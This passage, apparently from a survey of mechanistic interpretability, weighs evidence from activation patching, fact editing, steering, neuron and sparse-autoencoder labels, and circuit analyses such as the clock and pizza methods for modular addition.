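Their other objections are better. Activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a disconnected part does not by itself show that something is wrong. In the small network, the choice of which direction "really" carries the signal is also arbitrary, because rotating the coordinates swaps the directions' roles. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix the MLP with the residual stream.

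Wu and colleagues also object to the score. The MLP patch reduced the model's preference by 46.7 per cent but changed its answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, and they regard this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components usually share a signal, so a component matters if patching it removes half the preference. In another experiment, on facts, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues rightly object that such a direction may simply make the model return the second answer. This criticism does not apply to the experiment on names, which tested the direction on new names and sentence templates.

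The two groups' measurements agree closely. Wu and colleagues changed the answer in about 70 per cent of cases through the residual stream and in 4 per cent through the MLP. On either account, it would be a mistake to report that the MLP stores the order of the names.

### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

If researchers could locate a fact in a network, they might be able to correct it there. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tried to do both. Their method for locating facts, causal tracing, uses three runs. In the first, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". In the second, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", and the model usually gets the answer wrong. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one activation h to its value from the first run. The indirect effect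 of h is

IE = P("Seattle" | noise, h restored) − P("Seattle" | noise).

Meng and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name.

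To test this, they edited the weights. The second matrix W of an MLP turns a vector k into an output v. Their method, ROME, computes the k that represents the Space Needle and searches for an output v* that makes the model answer "Paris". It then changes W so that Wk = v*, while altering W's outputs for other inputs as little as possible. On a standard set of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8 per cent of the time. They took this success as confirmation that these MLPs store facts.

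If that is right, editing should work best in the layers where tracing locates the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. Tracing placed many of the facts outside the layers that researchers usually edit. For each fact and layer, they compared the tracing effect with the success of a ROME edit, measured as the share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that the edit achieved. The correlation was near zero at most layers and slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the layer usually edited with ROME. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent.

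That last comparison is a slightly unfair test of tracing, because ROME averaged over 96 per cent success at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which left little variation among the other layers to explain. However, they also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Many of these combinations left far more variance unexplained, and tracing still explained at most another 3.2 percentage points.

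Hase and colleagues still accept that tracing shows where the model carries information about a fact during a run, but they hold that editing shows where a change can override that information. They suggest that many layers could store a fact but only some do. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact. But if editing works at almost every layer, its success at one layer is poor evidence that the fact was stored there.

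The subspace illusion is a possible explanation. Makelov and colleagues showed that a ROME edit has nearly the same effect as an intervention on a single direction in the MLP's activations. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the intervention had almost no effect. An edit may therefore work by opening a route that the model did not use to recall the fact. Both editing studies used short English prompts and models that are small by current standards, so the relationship could differ for other kinds of knowledge or in larger models.

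### Steering in other models

Steering results often come from a few models and may not carry over to others. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Two of the methods, function vectors and task vectors, compress worked examples of a task (such as naming a country's capital) into a vector. Adding or inserting that vector should make the model perform the task without examples. A function vector is a sum of average outputs from selected attention heads, and a task vector is the whole residual stream at one layer.

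The researchers compared each steered model's performance with that of the same model given five examples in its prompt. The table shows the percentage of model-task combinations in which steering reached a given share of the five-example performance.

| Method | At least half | At least 90 per cent | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47 | 20 | 12 |
| Function vector, best settings found | 76 | 52 | 28 |
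| Task vector, best layer | 69 | 35 | 16 |

These figures are generous because they use the best layer for each combination, and even so, about a quarter of combinations never reached half. The results also weaken the idea that only a few heads are responsible for a task. In one Mistral model, the vector for country capitals had no useful effect until it included 128 heads, a tenth of the total, and it kept improving up to 512. Da Silva and colleagues could not establish why models differ so much.

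Steering can also be unreliable within a single model. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which vectors worked on average but had no effect on some inputs and the opposite effect on others. If steering raises a score by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half, the average effect is still +0.5.

### Moving a part's activation to another prompt

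A more demanding test is to copy a part's activation into a new context and check whether it carries its supposed content with it. In June 2026 Quirke applied this test to attention heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on five kinds of problem: arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. A head first had to pass three easier tests. Ablating it had to damage one kind of problem more than the others, a probe had to identify the task from it, and restoring its activation on the same prompt had to repair the damage. For heads that passed, Quirke then copied the activation from a prompt for one operation into a prompt for another.

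In the Qwen model, ablating five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer to clock-time problems by 1.875, which divides the probability by about 6.5. The largest drop on any other kind of problem was 0.486. Restoring the leading head's activations on the prompt repaired 82 per cent of the damage from ablating that head. Copying its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209. In the control, copying its activation from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338, so the head was carrying something broader than the choice of operation.

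Eight heads or groups of heads passed all three easier tests, but none passed the transfer test. In five cases the copied activation had almost no effect or the wrong effect, and in the other three the controls had similar effects.

Some part of these models may still hold a transferable operation, despite the failures. Quirke ran the full test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and problem. To check the method, he added a known function vector to Qwen on prompts that left the task open, and success rose from 27 to 80 per cent. The same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task. To pass, the heads too had to override an instruction, and Quirke had no example of an activation known to do so in these models.

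Whether a part has an effect can also depend on small differences between prompts. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) describes two features that both respond to the word "green" and promote similar words. When the team asked a model for the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature changed the answer from green to red, while suppressing the second did nothing. The second feature was connected to later features involved in writing colour codes for web pages. When the team asked for the code for green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

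The team then tested whether such connections help predict which feature will steer. They assembled ten groups of three to five similar features, only one of which affected the answer to a given prompt, and had Claude Opus 4.7 rank them. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5, the right feature's rank averaged 0.457 when Claude saw only the texts that activated each feature most. Adding the connections improved the average to 0.381, and also adding the words each feature promotes improved it to 0.355. Anthropic presents the results as preliminary, and ten groups is a small sample, but the results suggest that the texts that activate a feature are a poor guide to what it will do.

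### What an intervention result supports

The tracing result is good causal evidence that restoring the layer 15 residual stream at the last token of the subject's name makes the right answer more probable on average when noise has obscured that name in GPT-2 XL's input.

Claiming that the model *needs* this activation would require ablating it in an undamaged run and checking whether later layers compensate. Claiming that the fact is stored only there would require testing the other places it could be. Recommending the layer for editing would require comparing edits at different layers, and claiming that the activation carries "Seattle" as a reusable piece of information would require a controlled transfer to another prompt.

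If ablating an attention head doesn't change the model's behaviour, the head may be irrelevant to that behaviour, or another part may have compensated for its loss. Comparing the head's direct effect in an ordinary run with the total effect of ablating it can help distinguish these cases.

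## Claims about what a neuron or feature stands for

An intervention can show that a neuron affects a model's answers without showing what the neuron responds to. Researchers usually describe what a neuron, or a direction they take to be a feature, responds to with a semantic label, a short phrase such as "mentions of weddings". Researchers who give a neuron this label are claiming that it fires, meaning that its activation passes some threshold, when a text mentions a wedding and only then.

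### Two ways for a label to be wrong

The neuron may fail to fire on some texts about weddings, which lowers its recall, the share of wedding texts on which it fires, P(fires | wedding). It may also fire on other texts, which lowers its precision, the share of its firings that occur on wedding texts, P(wedding | fires).

Suppose a researcher runs 10,000 sentences through a model to learn what one neuron stands for. A hundred of the sentences mention weddings, and the neuron fires on 500 of the 10,000. The researcher reads the 20 sentences with the strongest activations, finds a wedding in every one, and labels the neuron "weddings". The table shows what the researcher would have found by counting across all 10,000 sentences.

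| Activation | Sentences | Sentences that mention a wedding |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 strongest | 20 | 20 |
| The next 80 | 80 | 40 |
| All weaker firings | 400 | 20 |
| No firing | 9,500 | 20 |

Precision is 100 per cent on the sentences the researcher read but 16 per cent (80/500) over all firings. Recall is 80 per cent. If only the strongest 100 activations count as firing, both are 60 per cent, so the figures are hard to interpret without the threshold.

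A broader label might fit better. Suppose 300 of the other 420 firings are on sentences about funerals and graduations. The label "ceremonies" then has a precision of 76 per cent (380 of 500 firings). If the collection contains 600 sentences about ceremonies, the label's recall is 63 per cent (380 of 600). The remaining 120 firings are on a mixture of topics. Someone could say the neuron stands for one concept, with some noise, or for several, depending on how broad a concept they accept and how much they care about weak firings.

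The choice of texts can also mislead researchers. For *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues looked up the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, separately for four collections of text that included Wikipedia and a set of books. A neuron's top sentences within one collection often had an obvious theme in common, but its top sentences in another collection could have a quite different theme. Each collection covers only a narrow range of the sentences people can write, so researchers using different collections could label the same neuron differently and each have convincing examples.

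Oikarinen and Weng, in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that a neuron's very highest activations account for only a very small percentage of its causal effect, so its weaker firings matter too. The inputs that produced lower activations were often very different from those that produced the highest, and could not be reliably predicted from them. They therefore describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts. The invented neuron, for example, might be three parts "wedding" and one part "other ceremony".

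### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Some neurons, called polysemantic, don't seem to fit any single label. The best-known example, in the image classifier InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions.

Two neurons can hold three features in this way. Let the features have the directions

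v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87),

which point 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, the activations are h = v₁. Later layers can measure how far h lies along each direction, which gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and then replace negative values with zero. The result is 1, 0 and 0, which is exactly right. If the first two features are present together, h = (0.5, 0.87) and the same procedure gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both appear at half strength. The scheme works well only if features rarely occur together, and most concepts are absent from most texts.

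Neither neuron here stands for a single feature. The first neuron's activation rises for feature 1 and falls for features 2 and 3, and the second's rises for feature 2 and falls for feature 3.

A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, though, and *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against treating the two as the same. Suppose two neurons represent only two features, with directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere and nothing is in superposition, but both neurons respond to both features. A label that is too narrow can also make a neuron look polysemantic, as "weddings" did for the ceremonies neuron.

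### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

If networks store features in superposition, researchers need to find the directions before they can label anything. A sparse autoencoder tries to learn them from a large sample of activations. It takes an activation vector h and computes one number for each feature in its dictionary:

f = ReLU(W(h − b) + c).

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, W is a matrix of learned weights, and b and c are learned constants. The autoencoder then rebuilds the vector from the features' directions d₁, d₂, … , dₙ:

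ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ.

There are usually many more features than entries in h, often eight times as many or more. Training adjusts all the learned quantities to minimise

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ).

The first term penalises a poor copy. The second penalises large feature activations and pushes most of them to zero, so any one text activates only a few features. Researchers fix the length of each direction at 1, because the autoencoder could otherwise shrink the second term by making the activations tiny and the directions long. A higher λ gives fewer active features and a worse copy. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the k largest activations.

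This loss has no term for meaning. Researchers hope that the lowest-loss way to rebuild activations from a few features will use features that people recognise, and it often does. But the loss can also favour features that don't match their labels.

One such effect is feature splitting. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained dictionaries of several sizes on the same small language model. A dictionary of 512 features had one feature for base64, a way of writing files as strings of letters and digits. A dictionary of 4,096 features had three, which divided the same kind of text among them. The loss does not determine which dictionary is right, so the number of "concepts" a researcher counts in a model depends partly on the size of the dictionary.

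The other effect, feature absorption, lowers a feature's recall by keeping it from firing on some inputs that it should fire on. Suppose a network represents "begins with S" by a direction s and the word "short" by a direction t, both of length 1 and at right angles. On the word "short", h = s + t. An autoencoder with one feature for each direction reconstructs h with two activations of 1, at a penalty of 2λ. It could instead give the "short" feature the combined direction (s + t)/√2 and an activation of √2. The reconstruction is equally accurate, and the penalty falls to 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the second arrangement, in which the "begins with S" feature doesn't fire on "short".

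In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin and colleagues found such gaps in real autoencoders. These gaps are hard to notice because every text on which the feature fires fits the label. To find them, a researcher has to look for words that begin with S and check which ones the feature misses.

### Automatic labels and their scores

A dictionary may have tens of thousands of features for one layer, so researchers have language models write the labels. An OpenAI team introduced the standard procedure in 2023. GPT-4 reads excerpts on which a neuron fires strongly, with the activation marked on each token, and writes a short explanation. A second model is given only the explanation and some text, and predicts each token's activation. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. It is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and about 0 if the explanation is useless.

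In the first results, GPT-4's explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, or 1.7 per cent, according to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. A low score doesn't show why an explanation failed. The neuron may have no short description, the first model may have missed it, or the second may have applied a good description badly.

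*NeuronScope* (2026) describes a system that uses several language-model agents to explain what a neuron responds to. The agents separate the different meanings in texts that strongly activate the neuron, and revise their explanations after comparing them with its activations. On three open models, these explanations correlated better with the activations than those from earlier methods that write a label in one pass. But because the system starts from texts with high activations, it may still miss what texts with weaker activations have in common.

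In detection, a simpler scoring method, a judge model uses the label to tell texts on which the feature fires from texts on which it doesn't. The choice of texts can decide the result. Suppose the judge gets the 20 sentences on which the wedding neuron fires most strongly and 20 random sentences on which it doesn't fire. All of the first group mention weddings, and only about one in 500 of the second group would. The label "weddings" would score almost 100 per cent, though it is wrong for 84 per cent of the neuron's firings. A harder test would include weak firings, and sentences about weddings on which the neuron doesn't fire.

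### What happened when researchers relied on the labels

AxBench, a benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues published in 2025, tested whether labelled features can detect a concept and steer a model towards it, the two things people want from them. The researchers took 500 concepts from the labels of SAE features for two Gemma 2 models, which should have favoured the SAEs. They scored detection by AUROC and steering on a scale from 0 to 2. To get a high steering score, a reply has to express the concept, follow the user's instruction and read fluently.

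| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| SAE feature chosen on labelled examples | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| Average activation with the concept minus average without | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Single direction trained for both tasks | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Written instruction to a language model | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When the researchers ignored the labels and picked whichever feature best detected the concept on training examples, detection rose from 0.70 to 0.92 (first two rows), but steering did not improve. So the dictionary often contained a good detector, but the label pointed to a different feature.

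In *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), Arad, Mueller and Belinkov offered an explanation for the poor steering. Some features mainly track patterns in the input, while others have a recognisable effect on the output, and few do both well. Labels are based on inputs, so researchers who choose features by label tend to pick the first kind. When the team discarded features with little effect on the output, steering scores rose two- to threefold, which made SAEs competitive with methods trained on labelled data. Tripling the SAE score of 0.17 from AxBench would give about 0.5, close to the score for the trained direction but well below the score for a written instruction.

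AxBench is therefore good evidence that the labels on SAE features are an unreliable guide to which feature to use. Some people read it as showing that the features themselves are useless, but it supports that only weakly.

### The dispute over whether neurons are already legible

The debate returned to neurons in October 2026, when Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons can be understood as they are and that researchers had misread the famous examples of tangling. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and had helped find some of those examples.

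In one InceptionV1 circuit, a car detector seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. Cammarata and Chris Olah, who found the circuit in 2019, thought the network was storing the car feature in the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. If so, the circuit is poor evidence of superposition, because storing a feature this way is useless unless something recovers it. He has also changed his mind about the neuron for cats and cars. It responds to a V shape that both share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

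Cammarata's stronger evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1, in which almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. He used later improvements to the architecture, kept the size and training data the same, and judged 99 to 100 per cent of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. He then varied the size over a 300-fold range. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars where a larger version had several for particular kinds. These neurons did not combine unrelated things, although superposition would predict that they would.

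This is a problem for the view that InceptionV1 was hard to interpret because it had too few neurons. It applies less directly to language models, which have to represent far more concepts than an image classifier.

For language models, Cammarata relies on a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Neurons in such models multiply two quantities, a gate and a value, so their activations can be positive or negative. A positive activation adds a multiple of the neuron's output vector to the residual stream, and a negative one subtracts it. Cammarata calls the two signs poles and labels each separately. He estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. The model has about 1.6 million neurons, each with two poles, so even the last group would contain between 65,000 and 130,000 poles.

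Cammarata warns that these percentages depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for Donald Trump, for example, also activates weakly for people and objects related to him. Cammarata thinks a single cleanliness score is not very important, and says he included one because early readers felt lost without it.

Cammarata argues that much of what looks like polysemanticity is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to detect extensions of what it first detected as training goes on. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This history explains why the three share a neuron, which is what Cammarata cares about most. But it isn't enough for someone who needs a label to predict what is in the text, because the neuron's firing alone doesn't show whether the text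 is about home repairs or merely contains those two letters.

The claim that a neuron has "one main job" is hard to test, because a determined reader can find a connection between most pairs of topics. One control would be to mix the texts that activate two unrelated neurons and see how often the same raters still find one job.

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that three well-known researchers were unconvinced by the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford, who worked on AxBench, considers it little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of leading models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the overall picture much, and IBTimes UK's *Neural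 Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) adds that he thinks it stretches the word "readable" too far.

Hilton's figure and Cammarata's are compatible, because a researcher could have a good label for 90 per cent of the neurons and still not know, for almost any given answer, how they combine to produce it. Cammarata concedes that researchers do not yet know how much combinations of neurons matter.

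Potts's objection has been weaker since Goodfire published its measurements in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs (the experts). To test whether weak activations matter, they first set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' activations to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9 per cent. For a model with a loss of 2, this would lower the typical probability of the correct next token from 13.5 to 12.8 per cent.

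That seems to contradict Oikarinen and Weng, but "high" covers a much wider range here. Tigges and colleagues find that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. In a sample of 10 million tokens, the top 3 per cent is 300,000 activations, so a labeller who reads the top 20 sees almost none of them.

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write descriptions of neurons and tested these in three ways. A judge model used the descriptions to tell passages on which a neuron fires from random text with 95 per cent accuracy, though this is the easier kind of detection test. Agents also used them to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text. In the most demanding test, the researchers replaced a neuron's activations with ones that a model had predicted from the description alone.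 This repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from removing the neuron, at least where the neuron fires strongly. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. They claim only that a neuron's important firings have a small set of functions, which a short description can cover.

The sparsity result comes from one model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeats the test on 23 open models and measures how many neurons each must keep on a token to stay within the same 2.9 per cent. Larger models must keep more neurons, although these make up a smaller share of the total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, while the share falls from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. The other three families show the same pattern, with the number rising between 1.4-fold and about sixfold.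 Counting an additional MLP, which processes every token and which Goodfire had left untouched, raises the share kept in Goodfire's own model from 7.8 to about 18 per cent.

The post's title overstates the result, because the post measures sparsity and does not test the labels. The result is still a problem for anyone who hopes to read a model neuron by neuron, because even if every neuron had a perfect label, nobody could read 286,000 labels for one token.

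A narrow task can depend on far fewer neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had Meta's Llama 3.1 8B choose verbs that agree with their subjects, as in "The parents are". When they kept about 200 MLP neurons and replaced the rest with their average activations, the model's preference for the right verb stayed almost intact. Replacing only those 200 removed nearly all of that preference. Using SAE features instead of neurons gave no better results.

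Earlier comparisons favoured SAEs partly because those comparisons used the MLP's output, after its second matrix has mixed the neurons together. Using the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues also point out that using neurons requires no second network, so there is no reconstruction error to explain. Their result removes one reason for preferring SAEs, but it doesn't show that the 200 neurons have good labels, since a neuron can strongly affect verb agreement and also respond to many other things.

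*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in the image classifier AlexNet, principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, gave more complete and more understandable explanations than neurons did. Cammarata could accept this result, because AlexNet dates from 2012 and he blames old architectures for illegible neurons. The evidence so far supports him on modern MLP neurons when they fire strongly, but it is much weaker for their weak activations and for combinations of neurons.

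### When a feature fires and what it does

A label can predict when a neuron fires without describing the neuron's effect on the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that fires on a prompt about password-cracking software and on one about the author of a Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs, but in both cases it promotes the word "John". The software is called John the Ripper, and the Gospel is John's. An automatic description of when the neuron fires does not mention "John".

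Shone and Dunlap looked for neurons that add two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once, and found this in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Part of neurons' reputation for mixing unrelated concepts may therefore come from labelling only their inputs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, neurons chosen by both inputs and outputs steered models about as well as trained methods did. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than trained classifiers.

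If an input label scores well, a researcher can use it to predict when a feature will fire on texts like those in the test. A label for the John neuron might be "password crackers and Gospel authors", and it could have high precision and recall. But a reader of that label would have no reason to expect that switching the neuron off makes the model less likely to write "John". To find that out, a researcher has to look at what the neuron adds to the residual stream and then switch it off.

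## Claims to have found how a behaviour is computed

A claim about a mechanism explains how a network gets from a question to its answer. Labelling one neuron, or showing by ablation that one part matters, does not explain this. A complete claim covers the parts involved, what each part does, how they connect, and how much of the behaviour they account for together. Such claims are older than transformers. Barez and colleagues point to work in the 1990s that extracted finite-state machines, which move between fixed states according to simple rules, from recurrent neural networks.

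### Three tests of a circuit

To score a circuit C, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure the behaviour, for example as the right answer's logit minus a wrong answer's. Let m(C) be the result, m(M) the result for the whole model, and m(∅) the result with every part ablated. Arora and colleagues define

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

A score of 1, or 100 per cent, means that the circuit alone produces the behaviour as strongly as the whole model does. This is a narrower sense of "faithful" than "true to what the network computes", and a circuit can get a perfect score even if nobody knows what its parts do.

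A faithful circuit can also leave out half the mechanism. In the earlier example in which either A or B alone could produce a score of 10, a circuit containing only A scores exactly as well as the model. Completeness is a test for this. For every set K of parts in the circuit, removing K from the circuit and removing K from the whole model should leave similar scores:

|m(C without K) − m(M without K)| should be small.

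If K is A, the circuit's score falls to 0 while the model still scores 10 through B. The circuit is therefore incomplete until it includes B.

Minimality tests whether a circuit contains unnecessary parts. A part v passes if there is some set K of other parts such that removing v after removing K substantially changes the circuit's score. In the circuit of A and B, A passes because removing it after B lowers the score from 10 to 0. A third part that never affects the score would fail.

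A full test of completeness is rarely possible, because a circuit with 26 parts has about 67 million subsets. Arora and colleagues use a version that needs less computation: they ablate the whole circuit and check that the model does no better than with everything ablated. None of these scores measures whether the description of what each part does is correct, so that description needs separate evidence.

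### Adding numbers on a circle

The clock-face network is probably the best-supported case. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For 70 and 60, the sum is 130, so the answer is 17. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually got nearly all the others right too. By their account, the network works in four steps.

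1. **Place each number on a circle.** The vector for a number a contains cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. Adding 1 to a moves the point by k/113 of a turn. Since 113 such moves make exactly k full turns, 130 and 17 fall on the same point.
2. **Add the angles.** The attention heads and the MLP combine the two numbers using the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
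3. **Compare the sum with every possible answer c.** The last matrices compute cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc). This has its highest value, 1, when c is the right answer.
4. **Do this on several circles and add the results.** The network uses five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

One circle alone would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. With k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high falls only 1/113 of a turn from the right one, so it scores 0.998 while the right answer scores 1. If all five circles count equally, the scores add up to 5 for the right answer and about 1.4 for the one that is 8 too high.

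Nanda and colleagues support the steps separately. A Fourier analysis of the number vectors found appreciable strength at only six of 56 possible frequencies, and later parts of the network make significant use of five of these. The matrix from neurons to logits consists almost entirely of ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, with a remainder of less than 0.55 per cent of its size. Each wave corresponds to a direction in the neurons' activations. Along the direction for cos(w(a + b)) with k = 14, the activations were close to

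44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb),

which is almost exactly a multiple of the identity in step 2. Over the ten directions, the identities explained between 93 and 98 per cent of the variance.

The ablations are even more convincing. Keeping only those ten directions halved the network's loss, so what the explanation leaves out was slightly harming the network. Removing the ten and keeping everything else raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that comes from giving every answer the same probability.

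The account also showed that the circuit was forming long before the network's accuracy on new pairs jumped. The network fitted its training pairs early but began to get new pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delay that researchers call grokking. The team tracked how well the network would do with only the key frequencies, and this measure started improving after about 1,400 passes.

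### A different method for the same task

Similar networks can solve the same problem in another way. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add modulo 59. A standard one used the method above, which they call the clock. In another, they fixed the attention so that every position always contributed equally. It also placed numbers on circles and also reached perfect accuracy, but it took the midpoint of the two points instead of adding their angles:

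midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The midpoint lies on a line through the centre whose angle is half that of the sum. The MLP doubles that angle to get the answer. Midpoints for different answers fall in different slices of the disc, so Zhong and colleagues call this the pizza method.

The two methods make different predictions. The midpoint gets closer to the centre as the two numbers get further apart on the circle. On an ordinary clock, the pairs 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 all have their midpoint at the exact centre, although their sums differ. A pizza network's logits should therefore depend on a − b:

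- clock: logit for c = cos(w(a + b − c))
- pizza: logit for c = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Zhong and colleagues isolated three circles in the network with fixed attention and compared the logits with both formulas. The pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance on each circle, and the clock formula explained about 75 per cent. A wrong formula can evidently explain three-quarters of the variance, so a high percentage is weak evidence for a formula unless it is compared with a rival formula's.

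Both accounts initially had a gap in the same place. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, point out that earlier work described what goes into the MLP and what comes out, but not how its neurons turn one into the other. They filled the gap for pizza networks. Each neuron has its own offset φ, and the neurons' combined output approximates an integral over all offsets:

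∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)).

Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to an estimate of the area under a curve. This requires a neuron's output offset to be twice its input offset, and the measured offsets fit that rule almost perfectly. The team confirmed the results in another 150 transformers.

The complete logits of supposed pizza networks look more like the clock formula than the pizza formula, because the networks use extra circles at twice each main frequency to correct the answers for nearly opposite numbers. Someone who compared only the final logits could therefore have identified the wrong method.

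Many networks used neither method. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained to perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in circles, and the shares for networks with two, three and four layers were 10, 12 and 6 per cent. Some networks arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain those methods.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In the networks, each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and only the right answer belongs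 to every group. They found this pattern in transformers and plain MLPs with one to four layers. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as their theory predicts.

Their argument doesn't contradict Zhong and colleagues, because whether two networks use "the same mechanism" depends on how much detail the description includes. For example, two programs can both sort a list by repeatedly merging shorter lists but store the lists differently. A claim about a mechanism should therefore specify its level of detail. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the trigonometric method in a model that performs modular addition on images, so the method is at least not unique to small transformers.

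### From a mechanism to a proof

If researchers understand a mechanism, they should be able to prove something about the network without trying every input. Suppose an idealised version of the network, which follows the explanation exactly, gives the right answer for some input a logit of 10 and every other answer at most 6. If a proof shows that the real network's logits differ from these by at most 1.5, the right answer gets at least 8.5 and the others at most 7.5, so the real network must be right. If the proof can only show that they differ by at most 2.5, it guarantees nothing for that input, even if the network gets it right.

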